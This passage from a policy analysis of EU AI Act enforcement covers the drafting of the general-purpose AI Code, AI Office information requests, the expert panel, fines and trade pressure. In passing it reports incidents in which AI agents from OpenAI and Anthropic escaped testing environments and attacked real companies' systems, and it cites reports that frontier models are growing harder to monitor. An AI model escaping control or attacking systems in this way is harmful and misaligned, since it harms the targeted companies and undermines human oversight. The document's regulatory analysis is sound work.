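The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and draft the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped found AISI. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version in July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

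The best-known change between drafts made it optional to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Early drafts listed it among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. The third draft kept four risks on that list: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the experts were making assessments optional that Parliament had meant to be compulsory.

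Two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in their April 2025 report *Coded for privileged access* that the process favoured the companies. Model providers attended special workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. Most other participants joined large online sessions, where they could submit questions and vote for other people's.

The Commission had announced the workshops when it set up the process. It reasoned that the Code was mainly addressed to providers, and promised to share minutes with all participants. Article 56 of the Act also gives providers a distinct role. The AI Office may invite them to help draw up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

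The companies had better access, but that alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires evidence that the companies caused the change. The chairs may have had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate, for example by rejecting job applicants unfairly. Because the drafts were published, the companies' influence is easier to study here than in Sacramento and Albany, where the bargaining was private. A researcher could compare each change with the minutes of the workshop before it and with the companies' written comments.

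The Code also kept a requirement that California's legislators dropped, under which signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looked early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole while evaluators are scarce, and a company has little reason to search hard if failing to find one excuses it.

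Providers could weaken the Code by threatening not to sign it, but the Commission could threaten in return to impose common rules, which the Act allows if a code proves inadequate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, as CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. It also loses a possible benefit, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when setting fines.

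### What the AI Office has done with its powers

In its first year, the AI Office could ask providers about compliance but could not penalise them. It relied on discussions it calls technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission still describes as a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the summary of training data that the Act requires (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

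On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

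The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had already notified the EU under the Act of its models' attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not require it to report to California.

The summer's incidents were the Office's first difficult case. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the attacks because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*).

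In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months of enforcement, the Commission had therefore not opened proceedings against either company over the attacks.

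The reply also suggests that the Commission had not yet used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models. The Commission may still have evaluated other providers' models, or tested released models through ordinary customer accounts. If Narayan was right in July that only Britain and the United States could test the leading closed models before release, the AI Office had not run such tests before its powers began. Since then, the Commission has not announced any pre-release test of the newest American models.

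The outcome of the investigations may depend on whether the Act applies at all. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape a testing environment, and lawyers dispute this, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so the companies can argue that the exemption applies.

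The Commission has two possible answers. First, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Second, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company would reply that it meant to test inside a closed environment, but the Commission could respond that the agents acted on real companies' systems. The Commission would have a stronger case if the same models were already on sale in Europe, because their providers would then have a continuing duty to reduce the risks. California faced a similar difficulty with SB 53's exclusion for certain evaluations.

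### The scientific panel as a second source

The Act also created a panel of independent scientists who can warn the AI Office about a model. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Its members serve two-year terms, and most work in universities.

If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to. An alert gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model under Article 92 without first showing that the provider's information was insufficient.

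*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the panel's rules. The panel needs a majority of its members (31 of 60) to issue an alert. A member in charge of a panel task needs the support of a third of the members (20 of 60) to request a company's internal information. The AI Office sends the request to the company if it finds the request necessary and proportionate.

During their term, panel members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish their declarations of interest. These conditions are stricter than those for many government testers. But the panel is less independent of the AI Office, which runs its secretariat with the Commission's research centre.

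The pay rules may also discourage alerts. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office has requested, but the rules provide no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Suppose a well-supported alert takes 20 days of work and needs the votes of 30 other members. The member who writes it does nearly all the work, while the whole public benefits. Olson's theory predicts too few alerts in that situation, although experts who joined the panel out of concern about AI may be willing to do the work unpaid.

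Panel members can learn things that a provider didn't tell them, because they run their own research, can test released models as any customer can, and can hold hearings with outsiders. For information about unreleased models and internal safety records, however, they depend on requests that the AI Office approves and companies answer. The European Commission says it called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

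The Office can also learn of problems from employees, through a whistleblower tool, and from businesses that build products on a model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that these businesses can complain about the model's provider under Article 89. A business that relies on one provider's model may hesitate to complain about that provider. Whistleblowers are better placed to report what happens before a model's release, and are probably the only source of this information outside the control of company management.

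### Whether legal powers end the dependence

The powers have made it harder for companies to withhold information. In March, large providers hesitated to hand over even a summary that the law required. In the autumn, the AI Office rejected the voluntary disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic as inadequate, asked for more, and received replies from both. The threat of fines probably contributed, but the companies were also under public pressure after the attacks. Outsiders cannot tell how complete the replies were, because the Commission has not published them.

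When the Office demands documents, it still gets what the company chose to write down. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this point in a letter to EU leaders in November. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. The Commission's right to evaluate models under Article 92 is meant for such checks, but the Commission needs people who can carry them out.

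The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 on its AI safety team, according to Soares. If a thorough evaluation takes six people three months, the team could complete about 24 a year if it did nothing else. That would be enough for the few developers with the most capable models, but not for every release by more than 30 providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on those few developers.

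A large fine may not deter a company that is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion can avoid a delay that would cost €100 million by hiding a bad test result, and risks the maximum fine of €600 million. Considering only the fine, the company expects to gain by hiding the result unless the chance of discovery is above about 17% (100 ÷ 600). If the Commission usually imposes a third of the maximum, the chance has to be above 50%. A regulator with large fines and few testers could therefore deter less than one with smaller fines that often finds what companies hide. Bad publicity and the risk of a recall would add to the company's expected loss.

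The United States can also retaliate against the EU for using these powers. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission would be the one to fine OpenAI, and it also runs the EU's trade policy, so it would have to deal with any retaliation. The EU exports goods worth roughly €500 billion a year to the United States. Raising tariffs on them by one percentage point would cost about €5 billion a year if trade did not fall, more than eight times the maximum fine in the example above. American buyers would bear part of that cost, which makes the threat less credible.

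There is no public evidence that this pressure has slowed the AI Office. The Commission announced the Google fine despite the risk of retaliation, and asked American AI companies for information within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Four months is a short time for the Commission to prepare a case that a company is likely to challenge in court. It would be stronger evidence of trade pressure if the Commission's leaders postponed a case during trade talks after officials had finished preparing it.

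A company can avoid the Act's duties for a particular model by not selling it in Europe. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. On the assumptions used earlier for a British delay, a developer that earned €4 billion a year from European customers would lose about €67 million by launching there a month late. That loss would make most companies want to launch, but they might lose more if a European investigation found a problem that led to a recall elsewhere.

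In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, which also kept it off the European market. Its reasons apparently had little to do with the AI Act. According to Cornelißen, the spokesman who warned of recalls that month would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. Without that information, Europeans cannot easily tell which models their regulator has power over.

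Keeping a model off the European market doesn't keep its effects out of Europe, because an agent running on an American server can still attack a company in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Brussels renewed its push for global AI rules after the American midterm elections. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss them, though it would take time.
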